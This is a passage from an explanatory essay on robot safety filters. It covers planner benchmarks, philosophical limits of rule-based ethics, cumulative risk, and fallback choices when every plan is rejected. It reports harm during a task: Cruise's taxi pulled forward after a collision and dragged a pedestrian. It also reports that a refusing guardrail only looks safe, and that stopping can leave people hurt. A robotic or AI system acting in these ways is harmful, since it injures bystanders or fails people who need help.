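With only a general reminder, both models usually left out the precaution needed before a risky step. They did much better on the conditions that applied after the step, meeting 81.5% and 90.5% of them, perhaps because a model can infer from its own list of actions that the stove is still on. When the prompt stated the conditions, the models took nearly all the precautions, so they could plan the missing steps but usually did not identify them as necessary on their own.

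A filter could help here by telling the planner what is wrong with a rejected plan. *EMBGuard* tested this on tasks from the same benchmark by giving planners a description of the danger just before a risky step. When the description had both the hazard and the type of risk right, the planners in 90.4% of cases chose the precaution that human annotators had specified. This fell to 58.6% when the hazard was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. A planner warned of a fire risk when the real problem is a pan handle sticking out over the edge will address the wrong danger.

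Wrong descriptions of the hazard are common. On photographs of real rooms, the larger version of EMBGuard correctly identified the hazard in only 14.6% of the risky cases it had flagged. The figure was 33.4% for GPT-5.1 and 63.6% for people, who were tested on a sample of the same photographs.

Poor vision is only part of the problem. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a complete written description of each room, including details like which plates were dirty or made of metal. The models judged single actions in one test and wrote whole plans in another, for 243 tasks with an average of 12 possible hazards each. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but with an ordinary prompt, only 37.45% of its plans avoided every hazard, and 35.8% also completed the task.

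By these figures, a perfect filter that checked the one plan Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each task would permit 91 plans and leave the robot with nothing to do in the other 152 tasks. Each of those tasks had at least one safe solution that the planner did not propose. Some of the hazards were small, such as a cabinet left open at the end, so a less strict filter would permit more plans.

Better prompts reduced the number of tasks without a hazard-free plan from 152 to 37. Farag and colleagues added examples of safe plans and written safety guidelines, and had the model review its plan before the robot carried it out. Weaker models gained less, and the review sometimes hurt performance. With the review, GPT-5-mini produced more hazard-free plans, but the share of tasks it completed fell from about 80% to 61%.

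The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. A larger limitation is that the benchmarks test only whether a planner makes its own task safe. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), safety tests for robots still concentrate on simulated households. In the simulator that Lu and colleagues used, only the robot changes anything, so the tests cannot include a person walking towards an open hatch. A planner that overlooks the dirty plate in front of it seems unlikely to interrupt its work to help a passer-by, but testing that would require a simulator with people in it.

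## Whether a permitted plan is an ethical plan

Even if a better planner listed every plan the robot could carry out, including plan D, and the filter applied its rules without mistakes, the robot could still act badly. The rules may leave out something that matters, or the planner may choose badly among the plans that pass.

Alan Winfield raised a similar doubt about his own robots in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015). The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that his robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, which is a much weaker claim than that it can choose "the right action all things considered". Even a perfect filter shows only that a plan breaks none of the rules in *K*. Whether that is enough to make the plan ethical depends on how much of ethics consists of not breaking rules.

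### Side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a view of morality that fits a filter almost exactly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treats other people's rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone who holds this view and has a goal looks at the acts that break no constraint and picks the one that best achieves the goal. In a robot, the filter would do the first part and the planner the second:

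choose the *p* in *F*(*P*, *K*) with the highest *G*(*p*),

where *G* measures how well a plan achieves the robot's goal. Nozick adds that he does not mean to imply that any goals are compulsory. On this view, a robot that stayed within the constraints could do whatever its owner wanted.

A side constraint forbids committing a violation even to prevent a greater number of them, unlike a goal of minimising violations. In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless somebody punishes an innocent person for the crime. Punishing that person might minimise the total number of violations, but the constraint still forbids it. Nozick's reason is that people are separate. The person sacrificed has only one life and gains nothing from the benefit to everyone else.

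A further, practical argument for stopping at constraints is that people disagree more about what makes a day go well than about whether a robot may knock them over. A manufacturer that builds in only the constraints leaves its customers to decide the rest. Nozick's later work suggests a similar division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he came to see ethics as having several layers and thought a society may enforce only the first, which consists of negative rights.

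But the other layers are still part of ethics. An act can be unkind or selfish even if nobody has the right to prevent it, so Nozick's view seems to support using filters to enforce a minimum, but it does not show that every permitted plan is good.

Philosophers also dispute how much the argument from separateness proves. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Even if separateness limits what one person must give up for another, it may not follow that nobody ever has to give up anything. Nozick largely avoids the question of whether constraints still hold when keeping them would be catastrophic.

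### Duties to help

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguishes negative duties, such as not killing or robbing anyone, from positive duties, such as looking after one's children or aged parents. She also describes "forbearing to prevent", a way of allowing harm in which someone could intervene in events already under way but does not. One of her examples is a person who could warn somebody about a trap but lets him walk into it, which is very close to the cellar hatch case.

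Foot agrees with Nozick that negative duties usually come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) illustrates this with two of her later cases, in which a driver could save five people from a rising tide. Foot thinks the driver may leave a sixth person to drown in order to save the five, but may not run over and kill someone on the way to them. A filter that removes harmful plans first therefore gets the priority right.

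The plans that pass a filter can still differ ethically. In another of Foot's cases, a hospital has one large dose of a scarce drug, which can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thinks we feel bound to save the five. Rules that forbade only injury, theft and lying would permit a hospital robot to carry out either plan, although one leaves four more people dead than the other.

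A defender of filters can reply that saving lives belongs in the goal *G*. This would give the right answer here, but whether the robot acts ethically would then also depend on whoever chose the goal and on how well the planner pursues it.

Another reply, that robots have no duty to help, is less convincing for care robots than for lawnmowers. The reply holds that such duties come from roles, as when parents must feed their children because they are parents, and nobody expects a lawnmower to comfort its owner. But on Nozick's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can also acquire positive rights through special dealings with each other, most commonly a contract. A care home that accepts a resident has agreed to look after her. If it gives part of that work to a robot, the robot must do more than avoid harming her for the home to keep its promise. Nozick's account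 therefore leads to the same conclusion as Foot's on this point.

### Duties that no single plan breaks

Some positive duties are easy to write as rules, such as "bring every resident lunch by one o'clock". Others are what philosophers, following Kant, call imperfect duties, which require a person to help others but leave open whom to help, when and how.

Suppose a care home wants its robot to keep lonely residents company. Every afternoon, the robot can either talk to a woman who has few visitors or tidy the day room. Tidying on any one afternoon is fine. If the robot tidies for thirty afternoons in a row, it has neglected her, even though its plan broke no rule on any of those afternoons.

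An engineer could add a quota, such as one conversation a week. With a record of past conversations, the filter would remove the tidying plan on the seventh day if there had been none that week. This guarantees a minimum as long as the planner proposes a conversation. But a planner whose goal is a tidy room would leave the conversation until the last day every week and choose the shortest one that counted. A good carer would notice on Tuesday that the woman was upset and talk to her then. The quota is a reasonable safeguard, but it is much cruder than the duty it replaces.

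### A faster plan and a kinder plan

Even when nobody has neglected a duty, one permitted plan can be much better than another. Suppose a robot has to take an elderly man to lunch. He has agreed to be lifted, and both of these plans pass the filter. The kindness scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

| Plan | Breaks a rule | Time | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift him straight into the wheelchair | No | 240 seconds | 1 |
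| Greet him, then steady him while he stands up himself | No | 260 seconds | 9 |

The filter returns both plans, and a planner that minimises time picks the first because it is twenty seconds faster. The filter passes on no information about kindness, so swapping the two plans' kindness scores would change neither the filter's output nor the planner's choice.

Adding the constraint "greet people before touching them" removes the first plan, but the planner may then choose to say "hello" and lift him in 241 seconds. A planner that optimises for speed tends to choose plans that only just satisfy the rules whenever doing more would take longer. Each new rule raises the minimum standard, but the planner still ignores ethical differences among the plans that meet it.

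The alternative is to include kindness in the planner's goal. If the planner minimises

time − *w* × kindness,

it chooses the second plan when *w* is more than 2.5 seconds per point, since that plan takes 20 seconds longer and scores 8 points more. The designer now has to decide how many seconds a point of kindness is worth, and has to find a way to measure it. A defender of side constraints would call this a choice about the quality of the service, which the care home can make for itself. That is fair, but somebody has to make it. With a filter and an ordinary planner, the designer has in effect set *w* to zero, perhaps without noticing.

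### Whether ethics can be written as rules

The examples so far assume that the rules in *K* are correct, though perhaps incomplete. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write an adequate set. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons. The first, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) calls the anti-codifiability objection, starts from the idea that programmers would have to make such a weapon replicate human moral judgement. If that judgement does not reduce to a list of rules, a filter could apply its list perfectly and still permit unethical plans.

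A care robot can face the same problem. Suppose a woman with dementia asks every evening when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. A ban on deceiving patients would let the robot tell her that he is dead, which would be news to her each time. An exception for truths that cause severe distress would let the robot hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient who wants to know it. Limiting the exception to people with dementia would still let the robot withhold the truth from someone in the early stages who wants it. A good nurse might ask the woman to talk about her husband, and would probably decide based on her mood that evening rather than a list of exceptions.

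One reply is that a filter doesn't have to match morality exactly, because its rules can be stricter. "Never push a person" forbids some pushes that would be right, such as pushing somebody out of the path of a falling shelf, but it never permits a wrong one. The designer can therefore rule out wrong actions without knowing exactly which actions are wrong. This works well for familiar kinds of harm when doing nothing is safe, but badly when someone needs help. Refusing to answer the woman's question at all, for example, may distress her too.

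Charisi and colleagues offer a more modest defence of explicit principles, which they think suit limited domains where designers can predict the situations that will arise. They think such systems lack common sense, creativity and sensitivity to things that nobody could predict. A team might therefore be able to write down the ethics needed by a robot that moves crates in a locked warehouse, even if nobody can write down the whole of ethics. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines which are both generally intelligent and good will have to make moral judgements of their own. Both positions imply that rules become less adequate as a robot's tasks become more varied.

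Designers who train a system on examples instead of writing rules still face hard choices. Charisi and colleagues point out that someone must decide which features the system uses. If it learns from the consequences of actions and ignores motives, for example, the designer has already partly chosen a moral theory.

The second objection from Purves and colleagues is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it does what a good person would do. They compare an autonomous weapon to a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of a certain group, but obeys the rules. All his attacks could pass Arkin's governor, and most people would still think it was wrong to send him. Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, such as the weapons making far fewer mistakes than people. The objection also applies to any machine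 without motives, however it chooses its plans, so it may be a reason not to give a robot certain jobs, but not a reason to prefer another design to a filter.

### Small risks that add up

Limits on risk cause a different problem, which appears only over many plans. Suppose a filter removes any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of injuring somebody, and each plan the robot carries out has a 0.5 per cent chance. Every plan passes. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury in *n* plans is

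1 − 0.995^*n*.

| Plans carried out | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

The last row could describe one robot over a few months or a thousand robots that each carry out one plan. Keeping the chance of an injury across a hundred plans below 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.01 per cent for each plan, which is a hundred times stricter.

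The chance of any injury depends on whether the risks are independent. If all the risk came from one hidden fault, such as a badly fitted gripper that fails either every time or never, that chance would stay at 0.5 per cent, but if the fault were present, the robot would injure somebody a hundred times. The expected number of injuries is 0.5 in both cases.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes the same difficulty for people. Many acts can each be too safe to worry anyone but dangerous together, and banning them all would be excessive. Nozick could not find a principled probability at which a risk begins to violate someone's rights. The tradition he works in holds that stealing even a penny violates a right, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive a cut-off. He also notes that trains may expose a passer-by to as much risk as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers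 in the gun. A society might allow the trains and forbid the game because trains are more valuable.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what the plan is for, which is a difficulty for the view that a filter is sufficient. A fixed limit allows the same risk for fetching a newspaper as for fetching heart medicine. The damage tolerated in Arkin's table varies with the target's importance, but the table is still applied to one attack at a time.

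A filter could instead keep a running total and block any plan that would take the month's risk above, say, 5 per cent. In the example, it would pass the first ten plans and block the eleventh. If the first ten were to fetch newspapers and the eleventh was to fetch the medicine, the robot would have used up the permitted risk on less important errands. Avoiding this requires comparing today's plan with plans that may come later, which a filter that tests each plan separately cannot do.

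### Mechanical conscience

*Mechanical Conscience* tries to regulate a whole course of behaviour. It gives each norm *i* a number φᵢ, which is zero or above when the robot satisfies the norm and negative when it does not. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. It calculates the deviation Ψ, which is the sum of *α*ᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ) over all the norms. The weight *α*ᵢ reflects how important a norm is.
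2. It replaces the proposed action with the one that minimises (size of the change)² + *η*Ψ, where *η* sets how strongly it corrects the robot.
3. It adds the remaining deviation to a total called mechanical guilt, *G*ₜ = Σ *γ*ᵗΨₜ, where the discount *γ* is at most 1.

For example, a rule with weight 1 might require a robot carrying soup to stay half a metre from people. If the robot is about to pass someone at 0.4 metres, the deviation is 0.1. With *η* at 0.1, the best correction moves the robot out to 0.45 metres, which still breaks the rule. With *η* at 0.2 or more, the robot passes at 0.5 metres. A plan filter would have removed the plan, whereas this system adjusts the action and may accept a smaller violation.

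The running total is the new idea, but it affects the robot's behaviour less than its name suggests. The correction in step 2 uses only the current deviation, so the robot does not become more careful as its guilt rises. Arkin's ethical adaptor, by contrast, takes weapons away as guilt rises. Mechanical guilt is mainly a signal for human supervisors, though a more demanding version of the system also plans ahead to reduce future deviations. The discount can also weaken the signal. If *γ* is 0.9, a deviation at step 50 counts only about 0.5% as much as the same deviation at the start.

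The system also does not solve the problem of small risks. Under its first theorem, the deviation is zero exactly when the robot satisfies every norm. A plan with a 0.5 per cent risk of injury satisfies a limit of 1 per cent, so it adds nothing to the total deviation. After a hundred such plans, the chance of at least one injury is 39 per cent, but the mechanical guilt is still zero. One variant adds a penalty for uncertainty about whether an action is acceptable, but a risk of 0.5 per cent can be estimated with little uncertainty. The designer would have to write a separate norm about total risk, which an ordinary filter with a memory could also apply.

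The main experimental evidence comes from a simulation in which four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Over 200 episodes, *Mechanical Conscience* compared four arrangements:

| Norms in use | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt (no system = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own behaviour | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
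| Also distances between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Also deadlock in the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

Nearly all the improvement came from adding a norm about the distance between agents, which is good evidence that rules for individual robots can miss dangers that arise between them. The experiment did not compare versions with and without the running total of guilt, so it does not show whether tracking guilt helps. The proposal leaves tests on physical robots and comparisons with competing methods to future work. The other two theorems show that a best correction exists under mild conditions and that giving deviations more weight in the planning goal never increases the expected guilt, but neither shows that the norms capture what matters.

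### Where a filter may be enough

A filter comes closest to being enough when the permitted plans differ little except in speed and cost. The nuclear inspection robot that Benjumea and colleagues built is a good candidate. It has a narrow task, staff choose its goals, and nobody relies on it for care. Whether it passes an obstacle on the left or the right usually makes no difference to anyone. Few people come near it, and its operator can estimate the total risk over its working life and set the risk limit for each plan accordingly.

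A hospital robot that delivers linen has work that is just as narrow, but it is a harder case because it will sometimes be the first to reach a patient who has fallen. Hospital staff could address much of this problem by adding a rule to call a nurse whenever somebody is on the floor, provided the planner can propose the call. The rule is easy to state because the duty is definite and the robot only has to pass it on to a person.

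A robot that looks after someone every day needs more than a filter, even one that works perfectly. Most of what makes such care good or bad depends on which permitted plan the robot chooses, and the person may have no one else to turn to. Charisi and colleagues suggest a fixed policy for decisions that could lead to a death and preferences learned from the owner for decisions that affect the owner's autonomy. A care robot built this way could keep a strict filter for serious harms and use a separate component to choose among the plans that pass. That component would have to take into account, among other things, that the man going to lunch prefers to stand up by himself.

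## When no plan is left: stopping, asking or planning again

A strict filter sometimes removes every plan the planner proposed, so the robot needs a fallback. It can stop, ask a person, plan again, or carry out a recovery procedure that engineers prepared. The right choice depends on why no plan is left.

### Four causes of an empty list

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few plans proposed | The planner never proposes plan D, in which the robot puts the soup down and warns the person | Planning again |
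| False reject | The robot mistakes a coat on a chair for a person and removes every route past it | Looking again, or asking somebody to check |
| Contradictory constraints | A visitor asks about a resident's health. One rule says to answer every question from a visitor, and another forbids discussing residents' health | Correcting the rules |
| No acceptable action | The person cannot hear a warning, and the robot can prevent the fall only by burning somebody | Choosing the least bad plan |

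Contradictory constraints are easy to confuse with true dilemmas. Constraints contradict each other because of how engineers wrote them. The conflict recurs whenever the same situation arises, and engineers can look for it before the robot goes into service. In a true dilemma, the rules are reasonable and usually compatible, but the circumstances make it impossible to obey them all.

The wrong response can make things worse. If somebody overrides the filter because they assume it made a mistake, when the planner actually missed a good plan, the robot breaks a rule for no reason. Planning again is useless if the robot has mistaken a coat for a person, because the filter will also reject every new route past the coat. In a dilemma, planning again takes up time the robot could have used to limit the harm.

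The filter returns the same empty set in all four cases. A log of which constraint removed each plan helps, but it may not show which case applies. If the rule against letting people come to harm removed plans A, B and C, the planner may have missed plan D, the robot may wrongly believe that the hatch is open, or the robot may have no way to prevent the fall. A planner that searches every possible plan could rule out a missed plan. A language model generates only a few of the possible plans, so its failure to find a good one is weak evidence that none exists.

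How common each cause is also matters. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, about five in six of the plans that the filter removed were good. If the planner proposes one plan at a time, every removal leaves an empty list, so about five in six empty lists would come from false rejects. With three good candidates, the filter would have to reject all three by mistake. At a 5 per cent error rate for each, that would happen about once in 8,000 decisions if the mistakes were independent, but they often aren't, because one coat can make the filter remove all three routes.

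### Stopping

Many filters fall back on stopping or something close to it. Arkin's governor cancels the attack, and the nuclear inspection robot sets its speed to zero. Stopping is simple, nearly always possible, and easier to verify than a new plan, but it can also cause harm. In the soup case, a robot that stops lets the person fall. A robot that stops while helping somebody out of a chair leaves them half standing, and one that stops in a doorway may block people escaping a fire.

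A designer should therefore test stopping against the same constraints as any other plan, by computing

*F*(*P* ∪ {stop}, *K*).

Checking the option of stopping against *K* is only useful if *K* contains rules about states or outcomes. If every rule bans an action, stopping always passes, because it includes none of the banned actions. The designer also has to specify where the robot stops, because "stop here" may pass when "stop after clearing the doorway" fails, or the reverse.

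Driverless cars provide unusually detailed public evidence about how fallbacks fail. Their safety software deals with collisions and traffic rather than ethics, and no program removed a plan on moral grounds in the two cases discussed here. But a car that cannot carry on as planned has much the same options as a robot whose filter has removed every plan.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. It then moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her.

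That second movement was a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software would either pull over out of traffic or keep the car still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent, an engineering firm, investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the results with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the software lost accurate track of the pedestrian just before the impact and misclassified the collision as one in which she had hit the side of the car. The software was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not register the position as valid and the car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

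Pulling over usually reduces the danger from other traffic, but staying still is safer if somebody may be under the car. The right choice depended on where the pedestrian was, which the software had just got wrong. Robots in general face this risk, because they often need a fallback when their sensors have failed and may then use the same faulty data to choose one.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the term "minimal risk condition", which the industry uses for the state that such manoeuvres are meant to reach. The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action may be less risky. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. This threshold is cautious, like requiring a robot to confirm that the hatch is *closed* before it leads anyone that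 way.

A different check limited the harm by stopping the car when the pedestrian's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman. A robot should therefore keep monitoring its fallback while carrying it out. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said the new version would have kept the car still. Cruise has since ceased operations, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), an investigation summary by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

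### Asking a person

A person can often work out why the list is empty when the filter can't detect the reason. Someone looking through the robot's camera will recognise the coat, and may think of plan D. But the robot usually stands still while it waits, so until the answer arrives, asking has all the drawbacks of stopping.

Cruise's car did not wait for remote help. Staff connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving after less than two. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision, even if this holds up traffic. He suggests the designers may have been reacting to criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking the road.

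On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that a car waits until it gets an answer, which usually comes quickly. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

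Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Fewer than 1,593 of these were due to the dark signals, because the count includes stops for congestion and other ordinary reasons. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

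So the cars usually coped, but their failures sometimes delayed emergency workers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a stationary Waymo car, and another car that blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing that emergency workers were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

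Delays grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten remote workers each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with eight requests a minute, but if a blackout raises the number to fifteen, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 robots are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait a quarter of an hour. Staffing for an average day does not prevent this, because one event can make the whole fleet ask at once. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car, according to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

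Sometimes nobody can answer a robot's request for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Writing for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that if all wireless links had failed, Waymo's cars could not have received remote help. A robot that asks for help therefore needs a time limit and a tested action to take when the limit runs out. The right limit depends on how much harm standing still could do. A car with somebody underneath it should wait much longer than one blocking an ambulance.

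Waymo has since given its cars a way to tell when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests, and has set up alerts for sudden surges in requests. The first change seems especially useful because one confirmed fact can replace hundreds of separate questions, but it helps only with power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

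False rejects would also take up people's time. Suppose 100 robots each propose 1,000 plans a day, one at a time, to the filter that removes 590 plans in every 10,000. If they ask a person about every removal, they will make 5,900 requests a day, 4,950 of them about good plans. At a minute each, the requests would take about 98 hours, enough work for twelve people on eight-hour shifts.

### Planning again

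If a good plan exists but the planner missed it, the robot should plan again. Whether this works depends a lot on what the filter sends back:

- **Only the verdict.** The planner knows to avoid that one plan, but may return a near copy, such as pushing the person more gently.
- **The violated constraint.** The planner can avoid every plan that includes a push.
- **The facts and the predicted harm.** If the planner learns that the person is about to walk into an open hatch, it has a reason to think of warning them.

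Arkin's governor sends back the failed constraint, and EMBGuard sends back a description of the hazard, which helps only if the description is accurate. Sending back the facts may also help correct a false reject. If the filter reports that it removed every route because it detected a person on the chair, the planner can propose looking at the chair from another angle.

The robot also needs to know when to give up. Suppose there is an even chance that a permitted plan exists, and that if one does, each new attempt has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. After *n* failures, the chance that one exists has fallen to

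0.7^*n* / (1 + 0.7^*n*).

Every bad plan the planner submits is another chance for a false accept. If the filter catches 95 per cent of bad plans, the chance that at least one of *n* bad plans gets through is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance that a permitted plan exists, if all have failed | Chance that at least one gets through, if all are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 26% | 14% |
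| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% |

With these numbers, it makes sense to stop after a few attempts, even if extra planning took no time or computation. After ten failures, a good plan almost certainly doesn't exist, and any plan the filter then passes is probably one it should have rejected. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the planner keeps returning near copies of the same plan, the failures are much weaker evidence that no good plan exists.

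A moving robot also has a deadline for finding a plan. If it is rolling towards the hatch, it has to give up the search while it still has room to brake.

### Preparing a recovery in advance

Control engineers build this deadline into the filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that can provide a recovery action in any state, and an intervention rule that sets when the fallback policy takes over.

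To define the score, let ℓ(*s*) be the distance between the state *s* and the nearest failure, such as a collision. It is negative once the failure has happened. The safety value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over all policies, of the smallest ℓ that the robot reaches from *s* onwards.

In other words, *V* measures how far from failure the robot can stay if it does its best from now on. If *V* is zero or more, at least one policy avoids failure, and the state belongs to the safe set. The monitor's score *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same quantity if the robot first takes the proposed action *a* and only then does its best to stay safe. The intervention rule is

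carry out *a* if *Q*(*s*, *a*) > 0; otherwise, use the fallback policy.

This differs from asking whether the next action will cause an accident. Suppose a robot is rolling towards the open hatch at 1 metre a second and needs 1 metre to brake. Its filter checks the plan every half second, so the robot moves half a metre between checks.

| Distance to the hatch | Monitor that looks one step ahead | Monitor that uses *Q* |
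|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1.2 m | Carry on | Brake, and stop 0.2 m from the edge |
| 0.7 m | Carry on | – |
| 0.2 m | Brake, and fall in | – |

If the robot is 1.2 metres from the hatch and keeps moving for another half second, it will be 0.7 metres away and unable to stop in time. The filter has to intervene while a safe fallback is still reachable, so it must reject some actions that are harmless in themselves.

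Pandya and colleagues applied this idea to AI agents with ReGuard, a small language model that serves as both the monitor and the fallback policy. It learned by trial and error in simulators, which measured how close each action brought it to failure. ReGuard does not need access to the internals of the agent it protects, so it can work with different agents.

In the main test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles and stay on the road. At each step, the model read a written description of the car's position and surroundings, and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The team first let each model drive the whole way:

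| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| A controller that knew the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |

The team then used ReGuard as a filter on other language models and compared it with a guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash and, if so, refused to act. The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because each simulation ended when it refused, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Cars with this guardrail reached the goal safely no more often than cars with no guardrail, while ReGuard had the highest success rate.

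Adding a good recovery policy to the refusing guardrail hardly helped. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, more often than ReGuard, but the guardrail switched to it only when a crash was already unavoidable. Combining a filter that detects bad actions with a well-tested recovery policy is therefore safe only if the filter intervenes while that policy can still prevent a crash.

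ReGuard's monitor overestimated the fallback policy's ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover and wrongly accepted the other 44%.

Two further tests were less conclusive. In a simulated online shop, an agent had to get a basket under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, compared with five for the same model without the training, but GPT-4o also managed seven. In the other test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver and raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. The team had told ReGuard the correct steering action, so this mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

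The method needs a reliable simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which are easier to provide for collisions and budgets than for many ethical constraints. For example, there is no obvious way to measure how close a robot is to deceiving a patient, or to simulate the patient's reaction.

A plan filter could apply the same idea to physical harm by adding a constraint to *K* requiring that the robot be able to reach a tested fallback at every step of the plan. A plan to help a man out of his chair would pass only if the robot could safely lower him back at any moment. The filter would reject more plans, but the robot would be less likely to run out of acceptable options partway through a plan.

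It cannot rule this out, because other people and events can also put a robot in danger of causing harm. When *V* is negative, no policy avoids failure, and the fallback policy can only choose the action that comes closest to avoiding it. If the possible failures are of different kinds, such as a burn and a fall, distance alone does not determine which is worse, so the robot also needs a way to rank them.

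## When no plan is left: choosing the least bad one

In a true dilemma, everything the robot can do breaks a rule, and so does stopping or waiting for a person's answer. Suppose a person walking towards an open hatch cannot hear a warning, and the robot is holding hot soup with a visitor beside it. The robot can drop the soup and catch the person, but the soup will splash the visitor's foot. It can tip a china cabinet across the path to the hatch, or shove the person into the wall. If it stands still, the person falls. Each plan injures someone, damages property or lets someone come to harm, so a filter with constraints against all three removes every plan.

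When the filter rejects every plan, its output doesn't help the robot choose, because it rejects a plan that would splash someone's foot just as it rejects one that would break someone's neck. To pick the least bad plan, the robot needs to know which constraints each plan violates and which violations are worse. It may also need to know how badly each plan violates them.

### How often dilemmas arise

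Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, argue that moral dilemmas "pop up everywhere". They define a dilemma as a case in which a robot ought to do *A* and ought to do *B* but cannot do both. In their example, a care robot must keep a patient's pain as low as possible and must get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medicine. The patient is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller, which the robot knows is harmless in this case. The connection to the supervisor is down, so the robot must either break the rule about permission or leave the patient in pain.

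They also argue that any decision affecting several people can become a dilemma if every option hurts somebody. Dilemmas can therefore arise almost anywhere, but they may still be rare. Dennis and Fisher expect that most everyday decisions, such as whether to answer the front door, involve at most one ethical consideration. Neither pair counted how often dilemmas occur. Even rare dilemmas would matter, because if one decision in 10,000 were a dilemma, a robot that made 1,000 decisions a day would face one about every ten days.

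Scheutz and Malle suggest that the care robot might be able to resolve the dilemma by reasoning. If "ought" implies "can", the robot has no duty to get permission that it cannot get, so it may give the painkiller and justify itself to the supervisor later. This argument seems inadequate, because the robot can still obey the ban on giving medicine without permission, by doing nothing. To set that ban aside, it needs a reason to think that the patient's pain matters more, which requires ranking pain relief against the ban.

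### Ethan and the unmanned aircraft

Ethan is a decision program for an unmanned aircraft that ranks plans by the principles they violate. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, present the theory behind it, and the group's earlier paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes the program and three test cases. It works as follows:

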